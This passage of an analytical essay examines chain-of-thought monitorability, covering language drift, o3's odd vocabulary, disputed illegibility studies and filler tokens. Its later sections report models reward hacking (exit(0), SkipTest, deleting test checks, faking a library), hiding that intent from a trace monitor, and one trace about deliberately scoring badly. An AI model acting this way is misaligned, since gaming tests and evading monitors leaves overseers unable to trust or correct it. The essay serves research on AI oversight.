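max R(π) over B(δ) > max R(π) over B(ε)

A developer can always make a higher reward possible by allowing somewhat more drift. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers training models at the frontier may be unable to improve monitorability without harming performance. This conclusion would be more worrying if the theorem were about readability, but it is not.

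However, the proof is about answers. The model with the highest reward always gives the best answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so P assigns those answers some probability, and a model that never gives them has infinite drift. Mixing a little of the highest-reward model into the best model within the drift limit ε raises the reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the limit, because the best model already had the highest reward possible within it.

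Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. To see how much this concedes, split drift into two parts:

LD(π) = drift in the traces + drift in the answers, given the trace

Suppose a model writes exactly the traces that people write, equally often, so the first part is zero. Suppose that people go on to answer correctly 70% of the time, whatever the trace, while the model errs with probability e. Treating all wrong answers as one, the drift is

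0.7 · ln[0.7 / (1 − e)] + 0.3 · ln[0.3 / e]

At an error rate of e = 0.3, the model makes mistakes as often as people do, and the drift is zero. The drift is about 0.78 nats at e = 0.01 and about 3.5 nats at e = 0.000001, and each tenfold cut in errors after that adds another 0.7. The traces stay in plain English at all of these error rates. Capping this model's drift at 0.5 nats would therefore limit its accuracy to about 97%, while capping only the drift in its traces would not reduce its accuracy.

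The same construction rules out any version of the theorem that covers only traces, because a model in this framework can reproduce human traces exactly and still score arbitrarily close to perfect. This is possible because the framework treats a model as an arbitrary probability distribution, so the answer need not depend on the trace. Real models often do need the trace to reach the answer. Any conflict between readability and reward would have to come from that need, which the theorem doesn't account for.

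Sullivan and Koller still count this as language drift because, they argue, the trace's meaning must have changed. But a model could also use correct reasoning in plain English to solve a problem that people usually get wrong. People rarely write that reasoning, so it too would count as drift. By the same measure, a clear proof of an open conjecture would be far from human language. Experiments are needed to determine whether readable traces reduce performance, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested their third theorem experimentally.

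### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller's experiment tests a different idea, that new ways of writing arise as a side effect of learning new behaviour. If reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, then a model that can already nearly do a task should change little. Training only has to make its existing good behaviour more frequent, which researchers call sharpening. A model that can't do the task has to find new behaviour, and its writing may change in the process.

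The experiment used three small base models (models without any instruction training): Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each model was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions, using RLVR and SFT separately. Each combination of model and method was run with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

The study used legibility as a stand-in for drift. Three other small models read each trace cut off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and guessed the trained model's answer without seeing the problem. A guess counted if it matched that answer, whether or not the answer was right. The legibility gap below is the accuracy of these guesses on RLVR traces minus their accuracy on SFT traces, summed across the cut points. A negative value means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

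| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after RLVR | Legibility gap | Gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.08 | 0.23 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.61 | 0.79 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The accuracy before training counts both the first and the last answer a model gave, because the untrained models often answered the question and then made up new questions. The reward depended only on the last answer, so roughly two-thirds of Qwen's improvement in reward came from learning to stop. The traces that became harder to follow than the SFT versions came from Llama and Gemma, which had to learn much more. The gap is smaller for Gemma than for Llama. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma's low success rate, since a model that is rarely rewarded gets few updates and can't change much.

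In a second test, each reader was a model of the same type, trained by the same method with a different seed. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR read each other's traces within their own type less well than the SFT models did, with gaps of −0.17 and −0.09. Qwen showed the reverse, with a gap of +0.56. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifts in its own direction, so a model from another run may be a poor monitor. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation, though, because the SFT models all imitated the same worked solutions and so should read one another's traces easily.

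The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it comes from only three models, and only one of them could sharpen. Qwen differs from the other two in size and training data as well as prior skill. The task is easy and counts as unfamiliar only because the models are weak. Sullivan and Koller used it because it was the only dataset they found that had worked traces and that all three models could learn by both methods. They note that their models' traces were far less strange than the strangest excerpts from frontier models.

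The legibility score also depends on more than language, since a reader will guess worse if a trace leaves out a step, reaches its result late, or makes an odd mistake in normal English. The trace in which the model charges for a dog instead of its grooming might show a changed meaning or simple confusion, and an RLVR-trained Llama that fails three-quarters of its problems is presumably confused often. Matching the models' accuracy partly addresses this. Because the comparison is with SFT, part of the gap may also come from SFT making traces easier to follow. The experiment supports a link between hard tasks and less legible traces, but it doesn't show that less legible traces helped the models score higher.

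### Shorthand that saves no tokens

Reward can also cause drift more directly, by encouraging compression. Long traces cost money, so some developers reduce a model's reward as its trace gets longer. This length penalty favors any wording that conveys the same thing in fewer tokens, which could eventually lead the model to write in a private code.

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty, and at first sight its traces look like the beginnings of a code. An independent researcher gave the model puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal. Early in a trace the model wrote fairly complete sentences, but later it dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and abbreviated the animals' names.

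The abbreviations didn't save tokens, because common words usually have a token of their own. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Ct" are both one token. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 with the names written out in full.

"Dg" would save effort for a person writing by hand, which suggests that the model picked up the habit from human notes. Such notes are full of abbreviations, and a model that has read many of them may adopt the style when a problem calls for quick working. One of these traces also contained 也不知到, a misspelling of the Chinese phrase 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The final characters sound alike, so people who type Chinese by sound on a Latin keyboard easily pick the wrong one. Since the model doesn't type, it probably learned the misspelling from text that people typed this way.

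I think this counts strongly against the idea that V3.2 was inventing an efficient code, but less strongly against compression in general. The count used the animals' full names but did not put back the missing verbs, and dropping a verb does save a token. A length penalty could also encourage abbreviations that save no tokens. Training can only reinforce outputs the model already produces, and these largely imitate human text. The penalty could therefore favour the whole note-taking style, useless abbreviations included, because it is shorter on balance. The resulting traces would be terse, but a person used to reading rough notes could still follow them.

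The evidence comes from one model and one kind of puzzle. It also doesn't extend to o3's repetitions, because a string of "disclaim disclaim" isn't short, and people don't write that way in their notes.

### Safety training and o3's repeated words

Schoen attributes o3's repeated words to its safety training, which included SFT on traces that reason about OpenAI's written safety rules. The second theorem might lead one to expect SFT to reduce drift instead. Schoen first attributed all of the model's strange text to capability training, but changed his mind when he saw checkpoints from before the safety stage, in which the long loops were far rarer.

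The odd vocabulary was present before safety training, so the claim is only that the training made it more common. One earlier trace, which appears in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, contains the phrase "overshadow parted illusions" in the middle of an otherwise coherent argument about deliberately scoring badly on a test.

This evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI has released only a handful of the earlier traces, and comparing checkpoints from before and after safety training can't separate the effect of the SFT from that of anything else that happened in between. No one has explained how the examples would have had this effect, either. They may have contained some of the same words, or imitating a different style of reasoning may have disrupted habits formed in earlier training. Neither explanation would contradict the theorem, because its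 bound depends on the examples and may be very loose.

A reasoning trace can contain strange text without hiding the model's reasoning. A commenter on the post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* objects to calling o3's traces obfuscated. In a published comparison at maximum reasoning effort, o3 was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces are clean and easy to read.

The o3 case also shows why inheritance is hard to separate from other causes. A new model that starts by imitating an older one's traces may have picked up its odd words from them rather than from its own reinforcement learning. Filtering out traces with odd wording may not have been practical for o3, since nearly every trace seems to contain some, and a strict filter would leave little to train on. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't described how it trains its models before reinforcement learning.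 Inheritance also can't explain how the odd words first arose.

### Claude's plain traces

Claude's reasoning traces have generally been close to ordinary prose, and there are two competing explanations. The first is good initialisation. Reinforcement learning builds on the reasoning style a model starts with, so a model that already reasons in clear English may keep doing so. The second is training pressure, meaning that some part of Anthropic's training kept pushing the traces towards the prose of a helpful assistant.

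For a while, Claude looked like a useful natural experiment. According to one researcher who favours the initialisation explanation, Anthropic stopped directly supervising traces during reinforcement learning from Claude 4.5 on, though the newer models still began by imitating traces from older ones. If outcome-based training always made traces drift unless something prevented it, the newer models' traces should have become harder to read, but they didn't.

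Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures that its training had exposed some Claude models' traces to oversight. Schoen takes this as a reason to favour pressure as the explanation. He argues that there may never have been a Claude model whose traces were free of such pressure, so Claude isn't evidence of what happens by default.

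The defender of initialisation answers that accidentally showing traces to a grader in some fraction of attempts, with no instruction to judge them, might do little for readability. OpenAI deliberately trained o3 on example traces and seems to have made its traces worse, so nobody should be confident about whether an accidental leak would help or hurt. Schoen replies that this argument confuses imitating examples with receiving a reward that the trace can influence. Such a reward can plausibly shape traces even if imitation once backfired.

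Both sides have a point, and Claude is weak evidence for either. Their explanations also overlap more than the argument suggests. If an older model's traces were plain because of training pressure, and a newer model starts by imitating them, then the newer model's good initialisation is an indirect result of that pressure. The two sides still disagree about whether outcome-based training preserves a readable style once a model has one, or gradually removes it unless developers keep training for readability.

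To test whether initialisation alone can keep traces plain, a researcher could start two copies of one model, one on plain traces and one on odd ones, and give both the same outcome-only reinforcement learning, with no grader able to see the trace. If the plain copy stayed plain through a long run on hard problems, initialisation would be enough. Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with R1-Zero can't settle this, because R1 had both readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, while R1-Zero had neither. Their combined effect may not have been large. In Jose's study, where a higher score means a less legible trace, R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30, although other researchers dispute his results for R1.

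### The price of keeping to one language

DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward provides the closest we have to a direct measurement of what is lost by preventing drift. The earlier calculation can show how this reward affects training. Suppose all four attempts are correct, so the outcome reward alone would favor none of them. Three of the traces are entirely in English, and the fourth is 90% English. If training simply adds the language score to the reward for a correct answer, the totals are 2, 2, 2 and 1.9. The English traces then have an advantage of about +0.58, and the mixed one has an advantage of about −1.73.

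The language reward matters most when every attempt at a problem gets the same outcome reward. Small differences in language score then have a large effect, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies them. When only some attempts fail, the language score hardly matters, since a correct answer in mixed language still earns far more than a wrong one in perfect English.

DeepSeek's smaller test model did slightly worse at coding with this reward. 1a3orn takes this kind of drop as evidence that random drift can't be the whole explanation, since random drift alone would predict no drop. Sullivan and Koller cite the result as consistent with their third theorem.

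Neither inference is secure, because we can't tell from a drop in the coding score which of several explanations is right. Mixing languages may help the model reason. Equally, a second goal may divert some of the training from the first, as any second goal might, and the magnified penalty in the example above shows how. Or the model may have learned a useful way of working from bilingual people's notes, in which case the reward would penalise a human habit rather than a new language.

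Training a model to reason in a consistent language does not always reduce its accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced a small model's language consistency to zero. Adding a language-consistency term to the reward fixed this without reducing accuracy, so that model had not needed to change language to perform as well as it did. The paper also notes that this type of reinforcement learning tends to pull reasoning back towards a model's dominant language, so a model that changes language need not be moving to a new one.

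The reported effect of stopping language mixing on performance in small models therefore ranges from none to a slight loss. Language mixing is also the easiest form of drift to penalise, because a program can check which language a word belongs to. To measure the effect of stopping semantic drift, a developer would need a reward that could detect when "watchers" had stopped meaning the night staff.

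## Whether unreadable text contributes to the answer

If the strange words in a trace help the model reach its answer, penalising them could make its answers worse, and a monitor that skips them may miss part of the reasoning.

Suppose a trace for 17 + 28 + 35 reads "17 + 28 is 45. Marble marble marble. 45 + 35 is 80." The repeated words might encode information, such as how many numbers there are to add. They might also help without encoding anything. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, which it could use to work on the sum internally. Or "marble" might have become a cue that triggers the next addition. The repeated words might also have no effect on the answer.

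Deleting the marbles can't separate these possibilities, but combining deletion with other tests might.

| What the strange text does | Delete it | Replace it with dots | Compare many attempts at one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries content | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Attempts with it do better if plain words would work less well |
| Buys computation | Accuracy falls | Little change | Longer stretches do better, whatever the words |
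| Cues the next step | Accuracy falls | Little change if any token will do as the cue | Attempts with the cue do better, however short it is |
| Nothing | Little change | Little change | No difference |

Deleting useless text can also lower accuracy, because the model was trained with that text in place. Caleb Biddulph introduced the term "vestigial reasoning" for trace text that doesn't help the trained model, whether or not it helped earlier in training. In his example, the accuracy of a model trained to make biased loan decisions fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when a colleague prompted it to answer immediately. Biddulph thinks the drop was due simply to the unfamiliar format.

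In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) uses "vestigial" differently, for text that has no content but still triggers forward passes in which useful reasoning happens. Biddulph objected that vestigial means useless. They disagree partly about the word, but the two readings also imply different results once a model has adapted to working without the text.

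Biddulph proposed testing whether illegible tokens matter by removing them from a model's traces, or replacing them with dots, and fine-tuning the model on the edited traces with its original answers. If the tokens carried no information, the model should learn to do about as well as before. Matching its earlier performance would not quite prove that the tokens had been useless, since the model might have learned another way to do what the tokens did.

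### Jose's study of 14 models

Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, without the usual answer choices. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs).

GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. Jose also had it grade chunks of about 5,000 characters separately, to find where in a trace the text became hard to follow. On one chemistry question, R1 began in ordinary English, which scored 1. A later passage that scored 5 contained a stray word ("the benz Sibelius would have lost the D"). Near the end, a passage that scored 8 included "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts", and R1 then gave its answer.

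Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes produced illegible traces, but all of them returned to legible text for the final answer. Traces were usually very legible at the beginning and much more likely to be illegible later on. Illegibility had little to do with a model's size. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose concluded that reinforcement learning probably caused the illegibility.

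To test whether the illegible text contributed to the answer, Jose cut each of QwQ's traces at the first chunk that scored 6 or more for illegibility. He gave the model back the text before the cut, closed the reasoning and made it answer immediately. Wrong answers rose by 36%. He also found that reasoning models wrote less legibly on harder questions, even after he adjusted for the greater length of those traces.

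Finally, he sampled 100 QwQ attempts at each question and compared their legibility with their correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and the average was close to zero (r = 0.061). Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions, so this is good evidence that QwQ's strange text was not generally a better language for reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the text was useless, because the text may become stranger in attempts that run into trouble and need more help, which could hide a real benefit.

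*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* scores reasoning traces by how well weaker models can finish a task from an incomplete trace. Across 85,000 traces from 12 models, the best-performing and most efficient models produced the least useful traces by this measure. But a strong model may skip steps that a weaker one needs, so its trace could be hard to continue even if its wording is ordinary.

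Jose preferred what he called the vestigial explanation. Removing the strange text seemed to hurt performance, but attempts with more of it did no better. He also pointed to research in which reinforcement learning sometimes worked better when it updated the model only on the 20% of tokens where the model's predictions were least certain. The most important tokens there were the ones that moved the model from one line of reasoning to the next. Heavy training might reinforce those tokens and neglect the text around them.

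### What the cut-off test removed

The cut-off test removed legible text along with the illegible text. In the sum above, a cut at the first "marble" would also remove "45 + 35 is 80", and the model would have to do the last addition without writing it down. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the word "marble" didn't help the model reach the answer. A commenter on Jose's post made this objection with a similar sum. The cut also removed any time the model would have spent reasoning after that point.

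Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks, in case the larger chunks had included useful legible text around the illegible part, and got similar results. The smaller chunks made the cut more precise, but the test still discarded all later legible steps. A better comparison would cut fully legible traces at the same points. If accuracy fell just as much, legibility would not explain the drop.

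The commenter suggested deleting only the nonsensical words and then training the model on the edited traces. He was 90% confident that performance would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for traces as strange as o3's, because it's hard to tell which words matter. When he asked a Claude model to explain one of the passages, the only reply he got was that it was confused. He had wanted to run a similar experiment but never did.

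The grades have problems too. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave similar scores when it regraded the same traces, but that other grader models scored them differently. GPT-4o tended to give QwQ's traces worse scores when they contained a lot of Chinese, although almost all of it made sense in context when another model translated it. Traces with many phrases like "wait" and "maybe I" also tended to score worse, even though a reader can follow reasoning that is repeatedly revised.

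Some of the text that Jose's test cut from QwQ's traces may have been ordinary reasoning in Chinese, which one would expect to contribute to the answer. The link between illegibility and question difficulty is also less informative than it seemed, because a model probably hesitates more on hard questions and GPT-4o may have graded that hesitation as illegible.

The same researcher also gave QwQ complete traces, sampled several answers from each, and compared their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on the same question. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length, so it seems to come from those traces being longer. The experiment was informal and relied on the same GPT-4o scores.

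### The dispute over faulty servers

Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, which sends requests to various companies that host open models. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, objected that R1's traces are usually fluent even when long, and that badly configured servers can make the model produce "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words. R1's worst passages in the study looked to him like token soup and very different from o3's repeated vocabulary.

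Jose replied that some hosts had returned legible traces, but that OpenRouter had marked those hosts as running a quantized model, which stores its parameters at lower precision to save memory. When he excluded them, he found illegible traces fairly consistently. If he was right, the legible traces came from degraded copies of the model.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (April 2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using Novita as the host instead of Targon. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts ran R1 at the same reduced precision, so quantization could not explain the difference between their results. Each host's results cover 100 questions with three attempts at each.

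| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita trace scored above 5 for illegibility, and the few that scored 5 were merely repetitive or confusing. Novita's advantage was largest on the questions where Targon's traces had been worst. On questions with an average illegibility of 7 or more, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%, and the rest were partly correct. A faulty server would explain both the gibberish and the extra mistakes. If the gibberish were a private language that made reasoning more powerful, Targon's R1 should have done better than Novita's on those questions.

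Jose found this convincing. He conceded that bad server setups had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested each host's accuracy instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He still thought models made some use of illegible text, and that QwQ's results probably depended less on the host, though he was not confident of this. He also pointed out that strange text could be better for a model than no text but worse than plain text. Nostalgebraist agreed. He suspects Targon's gibberish did nothing, but he did not test this.

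R1's gibberish now seems to have come from one badly configured server rather than from reinforcement learning. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also failed to reproduce it using Novita, but did reproduce QwQ's high illegibility scores. It remains unexplained why Jose found R1's answers legible, since this kind of garbling can affect answers as well as traces. DeepSeek's own service no longer offers R1 for comparison, and Targon had stopped offering the model on OpenRouter.

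R1 and R1-Zero had similar scores in Jose's study, which suggested that R1's readable training examples had made little difference. Because R1's score is now in doubt, the similarity no longer suggests this. R1-Zero's score is hard to check because no service still offers the model, although DeepSeek had independently reported that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read.

### o3's odd words in a prompt

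OpenAI does not give outsiders access to o3's raw reasoning traces, so they can't delete words from a trace and have o3 resume from there. Some have instead put o3's odd words into prompts. One user asked o3 to invent a sudoku and scattered "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions" through the request. The summary of o3's reasoning, which is all users can see of it, did not mention these words. When the user substituted other irrelevant words, such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 remarked on them and treated them as a matter of style. The user suggested that o3's odd words work as padding that nudges its internal state, not as words with meanings.

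Another user tried the "glitch" prompt and got only a passing remark about a "more glitchy feel". When the prompt used rough synonyms of o3's words ("renounce sauce renounce visions"), o3 again mentioned just one of them briefly. Models see a lot of junk text in training and learn to ignore it, and a summary can omit parts of the trace. With so few runs, the original contrast may have been due to chance.

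Even a reliable result would be hard to interpret, because a model learns to treat a prompt as something a user wrote, while a word in its own trace follows from the reasoning before it. The model might ignore "marinade" in a request but still be affected by the word in the middle of a calculation.

In a related experiment, a researcher asked o3 to think about a phrase made of its own odd words until it worked out what the phrase meant. o3 tried reading the phrase as initials and as a cipher, then got stuck in a loop, writing it 14 times in a row without connecting the loop to the phrase it was studying. Because the words appeared in both the prompt and the trace, the result is harder to dismiss as a difference between prompt and trace. However, o3 may still be able to use words it can't explain, just as people follow many grammar rules they couldn't state.

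Some of the odd words clearly carry meaning. In one trace o3 wrote "This overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank user instructions". "Overshadows" there means something like "overrides", and deleting it would damage the sentence. But 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" in one set of test traces were in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade", which looks more like a verbal habit. Schoen, whose study of o3's vocabulary found changes in meaning, thinks the repeated sequences almost certainly have no function but that some other uses do. A test that deleted every odd word at once would not distinguish between these two kinds of use.

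### Extra tokens without content

Written reasoning gives a model both text to refer back to and more computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) warns that an improvement from written reasoning therefore doesn't show which of the two helped. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, separate the two effects. They add computation, but they are the same for every question, so they can't contain a step towards any particular answer.

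In 2023, researchers replaced the reasoning of commercial models with filler dots and found no benefit. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that filler could reduce accuracy in longer contexts. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with special training on problems that split into parallel parts. More recent models benefit without such training. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts.

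Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models without letting them write any reasoning. On one task, the prompt gave ten worked examples, then a question in the same format, such as "What is 4,821 times 7,306?", followed by a fixed string of filler. The model had to answer immediately. Each comparison below is with the same test without filler.

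| Model | Arithmetic, without and with counting to 100 | Four-digit multiplication, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic with filler, but this figure deserves less weight because the researchers could not insert the filler themselves through its interface, so the attempts they could count may not be typical. They also note that filler helps much less than ordinary written reasoning.

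These gains show that text without content can improve an answer, but they don't prove that extra computation is the reason. If it were the whole reason, any filler of the same length should help equally. Yet with Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that hurt multiplication most without worked examples helped most with ten. In one test without examples, filler still helped when the researchers blocked it from drawing on the question, so the model can't have been using those tokens to work on that question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may change where the model directs its attention or where the answer falls in the sequence.

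Filler can also help with a task that leaves no sign in the text. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. The model followed this rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, while its multiplication stayed equally accurate. The rule is easy to apply, since a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, which the model could check from their last digits. Filler made no significant difference with two harder rules.

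In another of their experiments, the text worked as a cue. They trained Qwen3-235B to answer the second of two maths questions, with separate reasoning for each, and penalised any reasoning about the second question in the first trace. The model learned to write an empty first trace and got 96.5% of the second questions right. Deleting that trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy completely. A deletion test alone would have suggested that the trace contained something useful.

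They also trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication with reinforcement learning, leaving the filler up to the model and directly rewarding only the answer tokens. Within about 30 steps, the model had converged on the NATO alphabet, colours and names of fruit. This filler barely improved its results, and the researchers found no benefit from filler that persisted at test time. A model can therefore come to use particular words heavily even when they hardly help it, so the frequency of "disclaim" and "marinade" in o3's traces is not evidence that o3's answers depend on them.

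## Reward hacking that goes unstated after training against a monitor

After training against a monitor, a model can write a fluent, sensible trace about repairing a program and then cheat on the program's tests. Unlike a trace full of "disclaim" and "marinade", this one doesn't look strange. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues named this behavior obfuscated reward hacking in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025. The term applies when a model keeps exploiting a flaw in the check on its work and its trace no longer reveals the intent to do so.

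If the model stops hacking, a trace that shows no hacking is accurate and the training has worked. If the model keeps hacking but still writes out its plan, a monitor can catch it and developers can fix the flaw. If the model keeps hacking and no longer writes out its plan, a developer who relies on the monitor can't tell it from a model that has stopped hacking.

Obfuscated reward hacking, unlike language drift, can leave every word with its ordinary meaning. It doesn't require hidden encoding either, because the intent may simply be absent from the text. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts any list, and two tests check it. Its trace reads "I should handle empty lists and duplicates", and its program just returns the two lists that the tests expect. If the model never wrote the plan down, no amount of decoding will recover it. (Models can also learn to swap penalised words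 for others, which leaves the plan in the trace in another form.)

In practice, researchers use "obfuscated reward hacking" both for traces that actively mislead the monitor and for traces that only leave out the relevant facts. Baker and colleagues define "obfuscating" more narrowly in an appendix, as actively leading the monitor to the wrong conclusion, so that the monitor does worse than random guessing. By their definitions, a trace that only leaves out the relevant facts is unfaithful but not obfuscating.

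### Two hacks in a frontier training run

Baker and colleagues first used a monitor only to observe a reasoning model while it trained on the coding tasks described earlier. The model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time and belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini.

During the run, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One called exit(0) to end the program before all the tests had run. The other raised SkipTest, a signal that makes testing software skip a test. Training reinforced each hack until it was pervasive, and the researchers then patched the flaw that allowed it.

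Both hacks leave a recognisable string in the code, so a simple text search could find them afterwards. The researchers used the search to build a fairly reliable list of real hacks, which is rarely available, and scored two versions of a GPT-4o monitor against it.

| What the monitor read | exit(0) caught | SkipTest caught | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
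| Trace, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Out of 100 such hacks, the monitor would miss 40 without the trace and five with it. Reading the trace made its alarms only slightly less accurate, with 77% matching one of the two hacks, compared with 81% without the trace. Some of the other alarms were for real hacks of different kinds. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught only 12% even with the trace, though it often failed to give a verdict. Baker and colleagues published two of GPT-4o's misses. In both, the monitor identified the behaviour but excused it, in one case because the model had also written some working code.

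The monitor also found hacks specific to a single task. In one task, the model decompiled a reference solution left in the files by mistake. In another, it built a fake copy of pandas, a data-analysis library, to get past the tests. It planned these elaborate hacks openly. However, the detection rates cover only the two hacks that a text search can find, and the monitor may have missed others that nobody has noticed. The researchers say they came across few hacks that it missed.

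### Adding the monitor to the reward

For their second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model and made cheating easy by letting it edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. This measure misses other ways to cheat, such as writing the expected answers into the program, so the true rate may have been higher. The monitor, again GPT-4o, read only the trace.

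When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model cheated more and more often. It also wrote down its intent so consistently that the monitor caught almost every case by halfway through training. The researchers then trained the model by rewarding only attempts that passed the tests without triggering the monitor.

Early in training, the penalty led to more honest solutions and no more cheating than before. Later the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor almost never detected, and it did so at a significant rate. It still solved more tasks honestly and cheated less overall than the model trained without the penalty. The paper's "light" and "heavy" optimisation refer to these earlier and later stages of training, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker penalty would have been safe for longer.

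OpenAI published an example in which a test expected a counter to read 0. In its reasoning trace, the model considered, in terse notes, several places where the program might be changing the counter incorrectly. It then removed the check from the test and left a line that does nothing. One line of the trace proposes fixing the program, "or test adapted to behavior", which might have alerted a suspicious reader. Anyone who read the edit would have seen the problem immediately. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple could succeed only because the monitor never saw the model's actions.

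### Why honest work wins at first

The same reward can discourage hacking at first and encourage it later, once the trace no longer mentions the hack. In an invented example, the reward is the chance of passing the tests minus the chance that the monitor flags the attempt. Honest work passes 20% of the time and the monitor never flags it, so it earns 0.2. A hack always passes, but the monitor flags it 95% of the time if the trace mentions it, so it earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. When the trace doesn't mention it, the monitor flags it only 10% of the time, and it earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

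As in the earlier sum, training favours attempts that earn more than the average. The table follows an invented run through three stages.

| Stage | Honest work | Stated hacks | Unstated hacks | Average reward | Honest work compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.095 | +0.105 |
| Middle | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.1935 | +0.0065 |
| Late | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.2625 | −0.0625 |

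At the early stage, the model produces almost no unstated hacks for training to reinforce. Honest work earns more than stated hacks, so it becomes more common. By the middle stage, one attempt in a hundred is an unstated hack. These hacks earn more than four times as much as honest work, so training makes them more common. By the late stage, they have raised the average reward above the 0.2 that honest work still earns, so training now makes honest work rarer.

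Letting the monitor read actions as well would help, but perhaps not enough. If it caught 60% of unstated hacks, as the action-only monitor did in the frontier run, an unstated hack would earn 0.4, still twice as much as honest work. The monitor would have to catch more than 80% of them for honest work to earn more. If honest work passed 95% of the time, though, it would earn more than even the original 0.9 for an unstated hack. The incentive to hack without saying so is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't yet do properly.

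The timing of the turning point depends partly on luck, because the model first has to produce a rare kind of attempt. Two runs with identical settings could reach it at very different times, and a short run might never reach it.

### Where the missing reasoning went

OpenAI describes the model as having learned to hide its intent. The experiment shows that the intent disappeared from the trace, but not that the model was still working out its hacks there in disguised form. Removing a check from a test takes little planning, so the model may have decided on the edit internally. It may also have acquired a habit of editing tests when a task looked hard, with no plan to conceal anything. Baker and colleagues didn't remove or replace the innocent-looking text to see whether the hacking stopped.

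These possibilities have the same result for a monitor that sees only the trace, but they call for different remedies. A better reader might find the plan if it is in the text in some form; otherwise, only the model's actions or internal activations can reveal it.

A related experiment suggests that leaving out reasoning makes a model less accurate when the task is hard enough for it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044. They rewarded it both for correct answers and for traces that led a monitor to predict a wrong answer. The model learned to do some of the steps internally instead of writing them out. This fooled the monitor almost every time, but accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60% because the model often got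 the unwritten steps wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model was much better at earning both rewards.

Baker and colleagues likewise think that a complicated hack, such as faking a whole library, may need reasoning in the trace, where a monitor could catch it. They expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

### The monitorability tax

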